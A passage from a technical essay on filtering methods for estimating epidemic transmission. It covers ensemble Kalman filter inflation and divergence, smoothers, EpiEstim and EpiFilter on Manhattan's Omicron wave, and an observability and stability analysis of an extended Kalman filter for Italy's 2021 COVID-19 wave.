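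Simulating chance does not solve the problem by itself. *Avoidable errors in the modeling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens* (2014), the preprint of the Ebola study, includes a stochastic model fitted with a particle filter. For Liberia, switching from weekly to cumulative data narrowed the model's 95% interval for R0 from 1.7–2.2 to 1.9–2.1.

Still, the criticism applies less to a filter that corrects its state every day than to a single curve fitted through all the totals. Each total is the previous total plus the new cases, as Alaimo Di Loro, Divino and colleagues (2021) note in *Nowcasting COVID‐19 incidence indicators during the Italian first outbreak*. If the filter moves the ensemble all the way to Monday's total, Tuesday's innovation depends only on Tuesday's new cases, so Monday's error counts only once.

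The filter comes closer to this when there are more cases. In a city with 100 new cases a day, chance alone gives the ensemble enough spread for a gain of about 0.9. Of ten false cases on Monday, the filter adds nine to the ensemble by the evening, and one remains in Tuesday's innovation. With five new cases a day, the gain is only about 0.5, so five of the ten remain on Tuesday and two or three on Wednesday. For several days, the filter then favours a β that is too high. The repeated errors therefore do the most harm in the small counties for which Engbert and colleagues designed the method.

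In large cities, the fixed variance is the greater problem. A V of 10 means a standard deviation of about three cases, but with 100 reports a day, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about ten, even without a weekend effect. The filter must attribute the rest to changes in transmission. Engbert and colleagues report that their results changed fairly little with V, but they warn that the real errors are complex and may change over time. They give no intervals for β, so the false precision that King and colleagues describe appears mainly in forecasts that are too narrow.

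### When did transmission fall?

The timing of the fall in β is less certain than the fall itself. In their April 2020 preprint, Engbert and colleagues mention a typical gap of about five days between a case's reference date and its report date, though the gap varies very widely. They describe the reference date as the time of infection, but in the German data it is normally the day symptoms began. The incubation period adds about another five days, so a typical report reflects an infection about ten days earlier. The model includes a 5.2-day delay before an infected person counts as a case, but no reporting delay.

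Most of the cases reported on 31 March–2 April therefore came from infections around 21–23 March, just as the contact ban began. The comparison with 17–19 March probably reflects the school closures and voluntary caution more than the ban, and it may understate the total effect of the measures.

Moving the dates back by ten days would not solve the problem, because the delay varies from person to person. Suppose infections drop overnight from 100 to 40 a day on 22 March, and the delay is equally likely to be any number of days from 6 to 14. Reports begin to fall on 28 March and reach their new level on 5 April. If we move these dates back by ten days, the fall runs from 18 to 26 March, so it appears to begin four days before the ban.

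Gostic, McGough and colleagues (2020), in *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*, found that subtracting a random delay from each case blurs the curve even more. Deconvolution, which calculates the infection curve that would produce the observed reports, recovered peaks and valleys best, but it is sensitive to errors in the assumed delays. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* instead builds the delay into the model. It calculates the expected reports for each day by multiplying the infections on each earlier day by the reporting fraction and the probability of a delay of that length, then adding the results. A filter could use the same sum as its observation function if its state included the infections of recent days.

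In the preprint, Engbert and colleagues also found that the estimated β dipped on the weekends of 22 and 29 March. They suggest that people may have met fewer others at weekends, and that fewer may have seen a doctor. Fewer doctor visits seem more likely to explain most of the dip, because variable delays between infection and reporting would have spread a real weekend drop in infections over many days of reports. The comparison between March and April largely avoids this problem, since both three-day periods run from Tuesday to Thursday.

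### Transmission between age groups

A single β per county also hides differences between age groups, such as those that arise when schools close but workplaces stay open. *Transmission matrix parameter estimation of COVID-19 evolution with age compartments* (Rosa, Pulido and colleagues, 2025) replaces β with a matrix for three age groups in Argentina: under 30, 30 to 64, and 65 or older. The entry λⱼₖ is the number of people in group j whom one infectious person in group k would infect if all of group j were susceptible. The number of contacts between two groups must be the same counted from either group, so six of the nine entries are independent. Rosa and colleagues estimate these six with an augmented state and a perturbed-observation EnKF.

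On synthetic data, the six matrix entries were not identifiable, even with daily cases and deaths for each group. Three runs with different starting values produced different matrices but nearly identical curves. More cases among young people can come from more contact within their group or from more contact with adults, and the counts look the same either way. To distinguish the two, the filter would need data on which age group infected the new cases.

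Rosa and colleagues instead estimated only the three within-group entries and set each entry above the diagonal to λⱼₖ = α λⱼⱼ λₖₖ, with α fixed at 0.25. All three runs then agreed. The estimated values were not exactly right, because the true matrix did not have this form, but the estimated Re was accurate except after sudden changes. When the simulated lockdown began or ended, the estimates started to adjust within days but took 20 to 30 days to settle.

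Even this smaller version needs cases and deaths by age. The deaths help to estimate how many infections go unreported in each age group, provided the modeller knows what share of infections is fatal. Rosa and colleagues estimated either the reporting fractions or the fatal shares and held the other set fixed.

They then made 400 forecasts of 30 days each from Argentine data between June 2020 and August 2021. The model with age groups had smaller errors in every age group than a model without them, though some forecasts went badly wrong when the trend changed. They measured the errors against the filter's own estimates of daily cases instead of the reported cases. Like the German filter, this one used cumulative counts.

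Germany's public data divide each county's cases and deaths into six age groups. But a county with five cases a day would average fewer than one per group. Rosa and colleagues caution that their filter may not be robust even for a city, because it assumes that the numbers change smoothly.

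## A sudden rise in transmission: why filters stop responding and how to prevent it

A sudden rise in transmission, such as a new variant can cause, is more urgent for a health agency than a fall like Germany's in March 2020. It often follows a steady period in which the ensemble has narrowed around the old transmission rate. The filter may then respond to new reports far too slowly or hardly at all, a problem called filter divergence. To prevent it, modellers deliberately widen the ensemble or wait for later reports before finalising an estimate. Wunrow and colleagues compared these remedies on 47,871 simulated epidemics and on Manhattan's Omicron wave.

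### A surplus of 30 cases that changes almost nothing

In the five-member example, the predicted cases had a variance P of 1,000 and the reports had an error variance V of 500. If β stays constant and nothing widens the ensemble, about 50 reports reduce P to 10. Suppose that a new variant then raises transmission, and the health authority reports 30 cases more than the ensemble mean. The gain is

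K = 10 / (10 + 500) = 0.02

and the update moves the mean by 0.6 cases, compared with 20 cases at the first report. One unit of β corresponds to 200 cases in that ensemble, so β rises by 0.003, when it would have to rise by 0.15 to explain the surplus.

Waiting for more reports helps little, because each one narrows the ensemble further. If the reports stay 30 cases above the old forecast, the filter closes n/(50 + n) of the gap after n reports. Closing half of it takes 50 reports, or almost a year of weekly data.

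The narrow ensemble would be justified if β had stayed constant. Here that assumption is wrong, and nothing in the ensemble's spread reflects the error. (In catastrophic divergence, a different failure, the ensemble's values grow without limit.)

The innovations can reveal the problem. If the spread is right, the squared innovations average P + V. If they average more than that and V is correct, P is too small by the factor

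λ = (average squared innovation − V) / P

For a surplus of 30 cases, λ = (900 − 500)/10 = 40. Multiplying the variance P by 40 raises it to 400 and the gain to 0.44, so the same surplus moves the mean by 13 cases.

This factor of 40 applies to the variance, so each member's deviation from the mean grows by only √40, or 6.3. If a program multiplied the deviations by 40, the variance would rise to 16,000, the gain would rise to 0.97, and the estimate would follow random fluctuations in the reports. DART's *Inflation*, the guide to a software package for ensemble filters, defines λ as a factor on the variance and multiplies the deviations by √λ. Wunrow and colleagues also estimate λ as a ratio of variances, but their printed formula multiplies the deviations by λ itself. If their program follows that formula, a factor of 1.5 multiplies the variance by 2.25. From here on, λ multiplies the variance.

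### Fixed inflation

The simplest remedy is to apply the same inflation factor λ at every report, as the Columbia group did with 1.02 in its influenza forecasts. Eventually the inflation adds as much variance as each report removes, and if nothing else widens the ensemble, the gain settles at 1 − 1/λ. The table shows the results for V = 500.

| Factor λ on the variance | Long-run gain | Share of a lasting change absorbed after ten reports | Random wobble of the estimate (standard deviation, cases) |
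|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 0.02 | 18% | 2 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 61% | 5 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 98% | 10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 99.9% | 13 |

With λ = 1.02, the variance before each report settles at exactly 10, as in the example's narrow ensemble. Real filters do somewhat better than those in the table because the epidemic model widens the ensemble while cases are growing. Still, a filter with λ small enough to keep the estimate steady in quiet months responds slowly to a new variant.

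*SARS-CoV-2 transmission dynamics in Mozambique and Zimbabwe* applied a factor of 0.015 to all compartments and to the transmission and reporting rates before every daily update. This presumably widened their spread by 1.5%.

A fixed inflation factor can also cause problems between two waves, when reports contain almost no information about β. The updates then barely reduce the spread of β, while inflation keeps increasing it. A daily factor of 1.1 would multiply the variance of β by about 300 over 60 such days.

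A random walk in the transmission rate β adds the same variance at each step, however narrow the ensemble is. Inflation multiplies the remaining spread, so it takes a long time to restore the spread once it has almost vanished.

### Adaptive inflation

Modellers usually find a fixed factor by trial and error. Estimating the factor from the latest innovation would avoid this, but a single innovation is very noisy. With P = 10 and V = 500, almost one report in five differs from the forecast by 30 cases or more even if the ensemble's spread is exactly right. About two thirds differ by less than 22 cases, and for those the formula gives a negative factor.

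Anderson (2009), in *Spatially and temporally varying adaptive covariance inflation for ensemble filters*, therefore treats λ as one more unknown, with a probability distribution of its own. Before a report arrives, λ has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. After an innovation d, Bayes' rule gives

p(λ | d) ∝ exp[−(λ − μ)² / (2s²)] × (V + λP)^(−1/2) exp[−d² / (2(V + λP))]

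The first exponential is the prior for λ. The rest is the probability of an innovation of size d if λ were the right factor. The filter takes the value at the peak as the new factor and uses the result as the prior for the next report. When λ is close to 1, the peak moves by approximately

s² × P / (2(P + V)) × [d² / (P + V) − 1]

An innovation larger than expected raises the factor, and a smaller one lowers it. The size of the step is proportional to s², so a tight prior makes the factor slow to change. Suppose that a report exceeds the forecast by 150 cases, almost seven standard deviations. If μ is 1.01 and s is 0.6, the factor rises to 1.16, which would sustain a gain of 0.14 instead of 0.02. If s is 0.01, the factor rises to only 1.01004, because a prior that tight gives almost no probability to factors far from 1.01.

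DART recommends an s of 0.6, based on experience with large geophysical models. Wunrow and colleagues started with a mean of 1.01 and an s of 0.01 (a variance of 0.0001). Their factor still changed during the simulated epidemics, probably because large misses recur daily when a wave begins, and each day's widening builds on the previous one.

The prior for λ can also narrow over time, like the ensemble. In Anderson's version, s generally shrinks to its lower limit and stays there, so the modeller has to choose that limit. A newer version in DART replaces the normal distribution with one that lets s grow again, by up to 5% per update at the suggested setting. DART can also pull the factor back towards 1 at every step, so it doesn't keep widening the ensemble when observations stop.

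The filter then computes a factor for each unobserved quantity. If r is the correlation between that quantity and the predicted cases, its factor is [1 + r(√λ − 1)]². With λ = 1.44, a quantity with r = 0.5 gets a factor of 1.21. In a quiet period, the correlation between β and the predicted cases is close to zero, so the spread of β hardly grows, which avoids the runaway widening that a fixed factor causes.

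Adaptive inflation attributes any innovations that are larger than predicted to too little spread in the ensemble. If the modeller has set the observation-error variance V too low, the filter widens the ensemble to match ordinary noise. A backlog of old cases that an authority publishes on one day also looks like a real jump in transmission, at least until the next day's report.

### Waiting ten days for a better estimate

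A filter estimates the state on a given day from the reports up to that day. A fixed-lag smoother goes back and corrects the estimate with the reports of the next few days as well. Wunrow and colleagues used a version called the ensemble square root smoother, with a lag of ten days and adaptive inflation. For the innovation on day t + 10, the weight for a quantity x on day t has the familiar form:

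K = Cov(xₜ, ŷₜ₊₁₀) / (P + V)

Members with a higher β on day t usually predict more cases ten days later. Because of this covariance, if the report then exceeds the prediction, the update raises β on day t.

Later reports are informative because the effect of a change in transmission compounds. In an SIR model with a four-day infectious period and 60% of people susceptible, raising β from 0.5 to 0.6 increases new infections by 20% at once, but after ten days they are about 120% above what they would have been. Random errors of 14% in the counts can hide a 20% increase but not a 120% increase.

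The disadvantage is that the final estimate for each day arrives ten days later. Wunrow and colleagues consider this a reasonable compromise, since health authorities often need about as long to finalise their counts. But if the smoother used only finalised counts, the two delays would total about 20 days.

### A sudden rise in 47,871 simulated epidemics

The simulated epidemics came from an SIR model with random infections and recoveries, in a population of 100,000 with 100 people infectious at the start and an infectious period of four days. The transmission rate followed an S-shaped curve from a lower to a higher value:

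β(t) = β₀ + (β₁ − β₀) / (1 + e^(−k(t − t_mid)))

Wunrow and colleagues tried many combinations of the four constants and kept the 47,871 that produced two waves. R0 ranged from 1.1 to 5.1. Most of the rise took from five days to six weeks, depending on k, so not all of these changes were abrupt.

They gave four methods the daily counts with random errors, and scored the results over two periods, one ending at the start of the second wave, when cases were lowest, and the other at its end. The table shows the error in R0(t) and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for daily cases. The CRPS measures how far a predicted distribution is from the actual count. Lower is better for both.

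| Method | Error in R0, to start of second wave | Error in R0, to its end | CRPS, to start | CRPS, to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAKF, no inflation | 0.27 | 1.17 | 39 | 186 |
| EAKF, fixed inflation | 0.31 | 0.53 | 36 | 93 |
| EAKF, adaptive inflation | 0.36 | 0.39 | 32 | 35 |
| Smoother, adaptive inflation | 0.11 | 0.19 | 59 | 62 |

By the end of the second wave, the filter without inflation had three times the R0 error of the filter with adaptive inflation. Fixed inflation was less dependable than adaptive inflation. Its error ranged from 0.24 to 1.28 across the scenarios, compared with 0.24 to 0.75 for adaptive inflation, so it did equally well in favourable scenarios but much worse in difficult ones.

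At the start of the second wave, the order of the three filters was reversed, because most of the rise in transmission had usually not happened yet and R0 had been nearly constant until then, which favours a narrow ensemble. In the example that Wunrow and colleagues plot, the second wave starts on day 99, and β is halfway through its rise on day 108.

The error measure also penalises spread, because it is the root-mean-square distance of all ensemble members from the true R0. An ensemble centred on the true value with a standard deviation of 0.36 has an error of 0.36, while one whose mean is 0.25 too low, with a standard deviation of only 0.1, has an error of 0.27. The wider ensemble may well be better for a health agency, and the CRPS, which rewards well-calibrated uncertainty, already favoured adaptive inflation at that date.

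The smoother had the smallest error in R0 at both dates, as expected, since it uses ten more days of data. But its CRPS for daily cases was almost twice that of the adaptive filter. According to the article's text, the smoother had the best CRPS at the end of the second wave, but this contradicts the article's table. The article doesn't explain the smoother's poor scores. Small errors in R0 may compound when the model simulates a whole epidemic from the estimates, and the smoother's narrower ensemble may not allow for them.

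The comparison has limits. The filters used the same SIR model that generated the epidemics, and the correct formula for V. The filter without inflation is a weak benchmark, because its β stays constant between reports. Many epidemic filters prevent collapse with a random walk in β, but the study doesn't include one. Every scenario involves a rise in transmission, and Wunrow and colleagues recommend further tests with step changes and seasonal cycles.

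### EpiEstim, EpiFilter and the Omicron wave in Manhattan

For real data, Wunrow and colleagues added two established methods, EpiEstim and EpiFilter. Both dispense with compartments and use the renewal equation, which calculates new cases from earlier ones. If Cₜ is the number of cases on day t and w_u is the probability that a secondary case follows u days after the primary one, then

Cₜ ~ Poisson(Re(t) Λₜ), with Λₜ = Σ C_(t−u) w_u

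Λₜ is the number of new cases to expect today if each case infects exactly one other person. Re is roughly today's cases divided by Λₜ.

EpiEstim, published in 2013, assumes that Re has been constant over the last k days and pools the cases from that window. If Λ is 100 a day and 120 cases appear every day, a seven-day window gives an Re of 840/700 = 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.04. A longer window gives a narrower interval and a slower response. Suppose Re jumps overnight from 1 to 2. With Λ still at 100, the next day's estimate is 800/700 = 1.14, again with a standard deviation of 0.04, so the true value of 2 lies far outside the interval.

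EpiFilter replaces the window with a random walk in Re:

Re(t) = Re(t−1) + η √Re(t−1) ε, with ε drawn from a standard normal distribution

EpiFilter calculates the probability of every value of Re on a fixed grid, so it has no ensemble to collapse, but a small η still makes its estimate slow to respond. In *Improved estimation of time-varying reproduction numbers at low case incidence*, Parag (2021) points out that EpiFilter uses all past reports, while EpiEstim uses only those in its window, which can be a disadvantage when cases are scarce. EpiFilter also has a backward pass that corrects earlier estimates with later data. Wunrow and colleagues used only the forward pass, so their comparison gave the smoother later data that EpiFilter did not receive.

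The Manhattan data run from 5 December 2021 to 1 July 2022. Without inflation, the EAKF diverged. With fixed inflation, its estimate of Re matched the adaptive version's until early February, then followed the general trend of the case counts. The adaptive EAKF, the smoother, EpiEstim and EpiFilter gave very similar average estimates of Re, but the uncertainty was widest for the adaptive EAKF and narrowest for EpiFilter.

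To check each method's uncertainty, Wunrow and colleagues simulated the whole wave from its estimates and measured what share of the actual daily counts fell inside the simulated ranges. A 95% range should contain 95% of the counts.

| Method | How well the simulated ranges covered the counts |
|---|---|
| EAKF, no inflation or fixed inflation | Poorly: first peak too high, then no further activity |
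| EAKF, adaptive inflation | Well, with ranges slightly too wide |
| Smoother, adaptive inflation | Almost perfectly |
| EpiEstim | Well, with ranges slightly too narrow |
| EpiFilter | Ranges much too narrow: less than 80% of counts below the 97.5% level |

Wunrow and colleagues tuned the two rival methods, EpiEstim and EpiFilter, on the same data. They searched over starting values, windows of 3 to 10 days and values of η from 0.01 to 0.5, and kept the settings with the best coverage. For EpiEstim they chose a three-day window, the shortest they tried, so a shorter one might have done better. For EpiFilter they chose an η of 0.02, a fifth of the default 0.1. They relate EpiFilter's narrow ranges to a warning in *Robust uncertainty quantification in popular estimators of the instantaneous reproduction number* (Steyn and Parag, 2025) that default settings can make such methods overconfident,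 but the η they used was not the default.

The coverage figures measure how well each method reproduces data it has already used. *Other methods*, a web page that accompanies Steyn and Parag's study, makes the same point about the CRPS, which no longer scores future predictions when the estimates already use the data being predicted. The Manhattan test therefore provides little evidence of how well any of the six methods would have forecast the wave.

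Wunrow and colleagues assumed a constant reporting fraction for Manhattan, which cancels out of Re as it does in the single-city derivation for China. If home tests had instead halved that fraction over two months, the estimated Re would have been about 0.04 too low, given the study's infectious period of 3.5 days. All six methods would share most of that error, so their agreement is not evidence against such an error.

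### Letting the data choose the smoothing

Window length, η and the inflation factor all settle the same question, which is how quickly an estimate may change. Steyn and Parag answer it for EpiEstim and EpiFilter by checking how well each setting would have predicted the next day's cases:

1. For each window from 1 to 30 days, calculate the probability that EpiEstim, using only the reports up to a given day, assigned to the next day's actual count.
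2. Multiply these probabilities over all days to get the likelihood of that window.
3. Average the estimates of Re from all 30 windows, giving more weight to windows with a higher likelihood.

EpiFilter follows the same steps with a grid of values for η. Averaging over the settings matters because several often fit almost equally well, and picking one would hide that uncertainty.

In a simulated epidemic with a wave-like Re, EpiEstim's default 95% intervals contained the true value only 8.9% of the time, compared with 81.1% with the averaged windows. In an epidemic with step changes, averaging raised coverage from 74.4% to 94.4%. EpiFilter's default did better, and averaging raised its coverage in the wave-like epidemic from 81.1% to 92.2%. Each of these figures comes from a single simulated epidemic. Steyn and Parag also found that EpiEstim's coverage gets worse with more cases, because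 more data make the method more certain of an estimate that wrongly assumes Re is constant within the window.

They then replayed the 2021 Delta outbreak in Auckland, New Zealand. The data strongly favoured a two-day window and an η of about 0.12. On 13 September the government announced that it would relax restrictions the following week because Re was consistently below 1. The central estimates of both averaged methods rose above 1 that day. EpiFilter's default estimate did so a week later and EpiEstim's 17 days later. However, the averaged methods did not show growth with confidence until 30 September, one day before the defaults, so a government that waited for that confidence would have gained only a day by using them.

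New Zealand's official modellers instead assumed one Re before the August lockdown and another after it. Officials reported a value below 1 on 29 August, two days before any of the four methods Steyn and Parag compared gave a first sign of decline. Like the lockdown formula that Lal and colleagues used for Hubei, this approach depends on choosing the right date and form for the change. If either is wrong, the estimate is misleadingly precise.

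A method can also smooth too little. *Risk Estimate under a Time-Varying Autoregressive Model for Data-Driven Reproduction Number Estimation* (2024) found that EpiEstim's estimates from weekly COVID-19 counts fluctuated rapidly for France and Canada and at times considerably overestimated Re. The paper's own method, which chooses the smoothing from the data, gave steadier curves. *A sequential Monte Carlo approach to estimate a time varying reproduction number* (Storvik et al., 2022) compared EpiEstim with a particle method for Norway. The two curves mostly agreed, but EpiEstim's intervals were much narrower, as they were in Manhattan.

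Automatic smoothing works less well when transmission changes suddenly. Steyn and Parag assume one level of smoothing for the whole record, so the same setting applies to months of steady transmission and to an abrupt jump. *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (Goldwasser, Tibshirani and Bilinski, 2026) presents ConvRt, which chooses the smoothness of the Re curve by leaving out every fifth day and testing how well the remaining days predict it. ConvRt was more accurate than EpiEstim on all six of the paper's simulated data sets, but at sudden jumps its curve was too smooth and its intervals missed the true value. Adding a step on the day of the change largely removed the error, but this requires knowing the day.

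ConvRt's most recent estimates are also less accurate because later data are missing. On simulated influenza seasons, its average error in Re was 0.006 to 0.008 when it had the whole record, but 0.025 to 0.041, four to five times as large, for the last seven days of a record that was still growing. To keep the estimates for these last days stable, ConvRt adds a penalty on recent changes in Re, but a strong penalty can hide a real change. In the 2023–24 influenza season, ConvRt almost entirely missed a sharp decline at the end of December when the penalty was strong, though with the setting chosen from the data it did detect that Re had fallen below 1.

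*Bayesian data assimilation for estimating instantaneous reproduction numbers during epidemics* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that infers when a jump has happened. The system, DARt (unrelated to the DART software), is a particle filter whose state includes a switch, Re and the number of new infections. Re changes gradually when the switch is 0 and can change abruptly when it is 1. The filter estimates the probability of each switch value every day, so it can stay steady in quiet periods and still respond quickly to a jump. A backward pass then corrects the earlier estimates.

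Yang, Wang and colleagues tested DARt on a simulated epidemic in which Re started at 3.2, fell to 1.6 and then 0.5 as interventions took effect, and jumped back to 3 on day 83. DARt followed these changes faster than EpiEstim and EpiNow2, a method that models infections and reporting delays explicitly, and its estimates fluctuated less. The test favoured DARt because the true Re followed a random walk with a few abrupt jumps, much as the switch assumes, and the other two methods used a default seven-day window. Without the backward pass, DARt's estimates picked up local fluctuations that were probably noise, so some of their smoothness came from later reports that a forecaster wouldn't yet have.

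## Italy's COVID-19 wave of 2021: proving that a filter's error stays bounded

Inflation, smoothers and random walks have been judged by how well they performed in particular epidemics, real or simulated. A mathematical proof could also cover epidemics on which nobody has tested the method. *Extended Kalman Filter-Based State Estimation for a Nine-Compartment Nonlinear Epidemic Model* (Melhani, Sferlazza and colleagues, 2026) gives such a proof for a model of COVID-19 in Italy from January to May 2021. Under its theorem, the filter's average error stays bounded if the first estimate is close enough to the truth and the noise is small enough. The paper lists five earlier epidemic filters, including the one for German counties, and none came with such a proof.

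### A filter that uses derivatives instead of an ensemble

An ensemble filter gets its covariances by comparing many model runs. The extended Kalman filter (EKF) gets them from the model's equations and needs only one run. Each day it takes three steps:

1. Run the model forward one day from the current estimate.
2. Carry the covariance matrix of the state forward with Σ ← MΣMᵀ + Q. The entries of M are derivatives, which give the change in each compartment tomorrow for a small change in each compartment today. Q is the process noise, extra variance for whatever the model leaves out.
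3. Correct the estimate and Σ with the usual Kalman gain.

Take an SIR model of a million people with 60% susceptible, 1% infectious, a β of 0.5 per day and an infectious period of four days. For the state (S, I), the matrix is

M = [ 0.995  −0.30 ; 0.005  1.05 ]

If today's estimate of I is 100 too high, tomorrow's I will be 105 too high and tomorrow's S will be 30 too low. If today's S is 1,000 too high, tomorrow's I will be 5 too high. Because of this small effect, the 0.005 in the matrix, the filter can use a count of infectious people to correct S.

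The EKF treats the model as linear around one estimate, which is accurate only when the error is small. But it uses no random sampling, so it is easier to analyse. Epidemiologists already use it. In *Estimating Unobservable States in Stochastic Epidemic Models with Partial Information*, Ouabo Kamkumo, Mbouandi Njiasse and Wunderlich (2025) used it to estimate undetected COVID-19 infections in simulations with parameters fitted to German data. The estimates stayed close to the simulated numbers even when the initial estimate was poor.

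### Observability in the SIR model

No filter can recover a hidden quantity that does not affect the data. A model is observable if its full state could in principle be reconstructed from error-free measurements over time.

Suppose that a health agency knows β and γ and measures I continuously. Rearranging the SIR equation for I gives

S/N = (I′/I + γ) / β

where I′ is the rate of change of I. If infections grow by 5% a day in the example above, S/N must be 0.30/0.5 = 60%. The measurement and its first derivative are therefore enough.

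For larger models, the same check takes the form of a rank condition. Write down how each measurement and each of its derivatives responds to a small change in every unknown. Here that gives two rows, one for I and one for I′:

| | Response to S | Response to I |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0 | 1 |
| I′ | βI/N | βS/N − γ |

The rank is the number of independent rows, and the state is locally observable if the rank equals the number of unknowns. The determinant of this table is −βI/N, so the rank is two whenever β and I are above zero. When I is zero, the second row is a multiple of the first and the rank drops to one, so without an epidemic, case data contain no information about immunity.

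The rank condition does not account for noise. In the example, an error of one percentage point in the growth rate shifts the estimate of S by two percentage points of the population.

### Nine compartments and three series

The Italian model has compartments for susceptible, exposed, vaccinated, hospitalised, recovered and dead people, and three for infectious people: I₁ for the original strain, I₂ for the Alpha variant and I₃ for super-spreaders. The filter receives the number of hospital patients H, total deaths F and the number of people with vaccine immunity. It also receives the transmission rate β(t) and the vaccination rate as known curves, which a companion study had fitted to the Italian data.

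Three series with their first and second derivatives make nine numbers, as many as there are unknowns. At the fitted parameter values, however, two of the nine are redundant. With T = I₁ + I₂ + I₃, the equations for hospital patients and deaths are approximately

H′ = 0.2 T − 0.113 H

F′ = 0.005 T + 0.0126 H

H′ and F′ both depend on the infectious groups only through their total, T, so H and H′ determine T and therefore F′. The same holds for the second derivatives, so the death series adds only the starting total, and the rank is seven instead of nine.

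One of the resulting ambiguities is between the Alpha group, I₂, and the super-spreaders, I₃. If 100 of the people in I₂ were really in I₃, the total T would be the same, and so would the number of new infections, because the model makes both groups 1.5 times as infectious as the original strain. The groups differ only in how fast people leave them. People leave I₂ at 35.5% a day, including 5% who recover through treatment, and I₃ at 30.5%. The swap would therefore mean five fewer departures a day. Exposed people become infectious at 20% a day, so having 25 fewer of them would mean five fewer arrivals. The two changes cancel in the second derivative of H, and a small change in the number of recovered people keeps the swap from showing in the vaccination series.

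They cancel only for a moment. The shortage of exposed people fades by 20% a day and the surplus of super-spreaders by 30.5%, so after one day there are about 4.1 fewer arrivals but only 3.7 fewer departures. This difference appears in the third derivative of H. Melhani and colleagues calculate its size by comparing the two groups directly, without including the matching change in exposed people. Including that change reduces the signal to about a seventh of that size, but not to zero. If treatment did not make the Alpha group recover faster, the two groups would behave identically and no number of derivatives would distinguish them.

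The problem comes from particular parameter values. The determinant of the nine-by-nine matrix is proportional to

(δᵢ − δₚ)² |r₁ − r₂|

where δᵢ and δₚ are the death rates of ordinary infectious people and super-spreaders, and r₁ and r₂ are the rates of recovery through treatment for the two strains. The companion study had set each pair equal to keep the model simple. If both pairs differed, two derivatives would be enough.

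The other ambiguity involves recovered people, who affect the measurements only if they lose immunity (at a rate of 0.001 per day) and are then vaccinated (0.005 per day). An error of 100,000 in the recovered group therefore changes the second derivative of the vaccination series by only half a person per day squared, while a single reading has an error of about 5,000. The recovered group is observable in theory but not in practice. Melhani and colleagues set its initial value within 2% of the official count of 1.48 million and use the model to update it. Ouabo Kamkumo and colleagues suggest one way to use more of the data, by dividing recovered people into a chain of compartments by time since recovery so that recorded recoveries inform the estimate.

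In a numerical test with four consecutive daily readings of each series, the information about the least observable combination of compartments was indistinguishable from rounding error. Six readings were enough to detect it, and the proof uses eight. Even then, the readings could contain 400 billion times as much information about the most observable combination as about the least observable one.

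### What the theorem guarantees

The proof applies a general result on the EKF that Reif and colleagues published in 1999. It has four conditions:

1. The filter's variance stays between two fixed positive limits for every combination of compartments. Informative data stop it from growing, and the process noise Q stops it from collapsing.
2. One forecast step can magnify a small error only by a limited factor.
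3. The error from treating the model as linear is at most proportional to the square of the estimation error.
4. The linearised forecast step is reversible, so two different small errors never become the same error.

The third condition is easy to verify for epidemic models, because their only nonlinear terms are products such as SI. The error from linearising βSI/N is exactly β × (error in S) × (error in I)/N. In a country of 60 million with β = 0.3, errors of 100,000 in S and 1,000 in I would make the linearised rate of new infections wrong by half a person a day.

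If all four conditions hold, the error ξₖ on day k satisfies

E‖ξₖ‖² ≤ C ϑᵏ E‖ξ₀‖² + ν/(1 − ϑ), with ϑ < 1

The first term is the effect of error in the initial estimate, which shrinks by a constant factor every day. The second comes from noise and does not shrink.

Melhani and colleagues don't calculate how close the start has to be, how small the noise has to be or how high the floor is, so nobody can check whether the noise levels they chose are small enough. They also support the first condition partly by computation. They evaluated the information in the data along the fitted epidemic and at randomly altered states around it, then argued that the lower limit holds for every feasible state. But the feasible states include one with no infections, and they note that the rank drops there. The guarantee is therefore most convincing for the middle of a wave and least convincing for the quiet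 periods, when other filters tend to lose track of the epidemic.

### The errors in a simulated wave

To test the filter, Melhani and colleagues ran the model for 150 days, added random errors to the three series and started the filter with errors of up to 20% in every compartment except the recovered. They then repeated the test with a model in which eight quantities, including β(t) and the hospitalisation rate, each differed randomly from the filter's values by up to 30%.

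| Compartment | Days to settle | Error with correct parameters | Error with parameters up to 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 4 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Deaths | 1 | 0.52% | 0.6% |
| Hospitalised | 5 | 1.48% | 4.8% |
| Recovered | never corrected | 1.49% | 2.5% |
| Susceptible | 25 | 1.51% | 13% |
| Infected, Alpha variant | 37 | 2.28% | 19% |
| Infected, original strain | 37 | 2.29% | 19% |
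| Exposed | 80 | 2.72% | 20% |
| Super-spreaders | 37 | 6.10% | 26% |

The errors are averages from day 20 onwards. Those in the third column come from a single run, and those in the last column from 30 runs. Melhani and colleagues summarise the single-run errors as 0.07% to 2.72%, but this range leaves out the super-spreaders. There are only about 14 super-spreaders, so in reality their number would vary by about 27% through chance, and the deterministic model does not include this variation.

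The filter added information about hospital patients, with an error of 342 patients compared with a standard deviation of 1,146 in the readings. It added none about vaccinated people, for whom its error was 5,286 and the readings had a standard deviation of 5,000. The assumed process noise for this group is nearly 40,000 people a day, so the gain is about 0.98 and the estimate nearly equals each reading. The figure of 0.07% therefore reflects the assumed accuracy of the readings. In the companion study, the model had missed the real vaccination data by about 200,000 doses.

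The last column is the better guide to real use, because the filter's parameters are never exactly right. With wrong parameters, the filter never diverged and stayed accurate for the measured quantities, but it was inaccurate for the hidden ones, and estimating those is the reason for using a filter. Even this test used simulated data from a model with the correct structure. The simulated errors were independent from day to day, whereas real hospital and death counts have weekly cycles, and errors in cumulative totals persist.

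### Why β(t) has to be known or change slowly

The filter also had the advantage of a β(t) curve fitted to all 150 days. A health agency working during an epidemic would not have the latest part of that curve. Melhani and colleagues explain that the filter could not also estimate a freely changing β, because every day would add a new unknown and none of the three series responds to β separately from the infections that β causes.

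In the SIR example, if β is unknown, the growth rate gives only the product βS/N, so a β of 0.5 with 60% susceptible looks the same as a β of 0.6 with 50%. (The two influenza cities with identical early reports and the reporting fraction in China raised similar problems.) A constant β would remove the ambiguity, because growth would slow at different speeds. With 1% of the population infectious, the growth rate falls by 0.15 percentage points a day in the first case and 0.18 in the second. But if β can change freely, a rise of 0.5% a day would cancel the slowdown in the first case, and the epidemic would look as if nobody were becoming immune.

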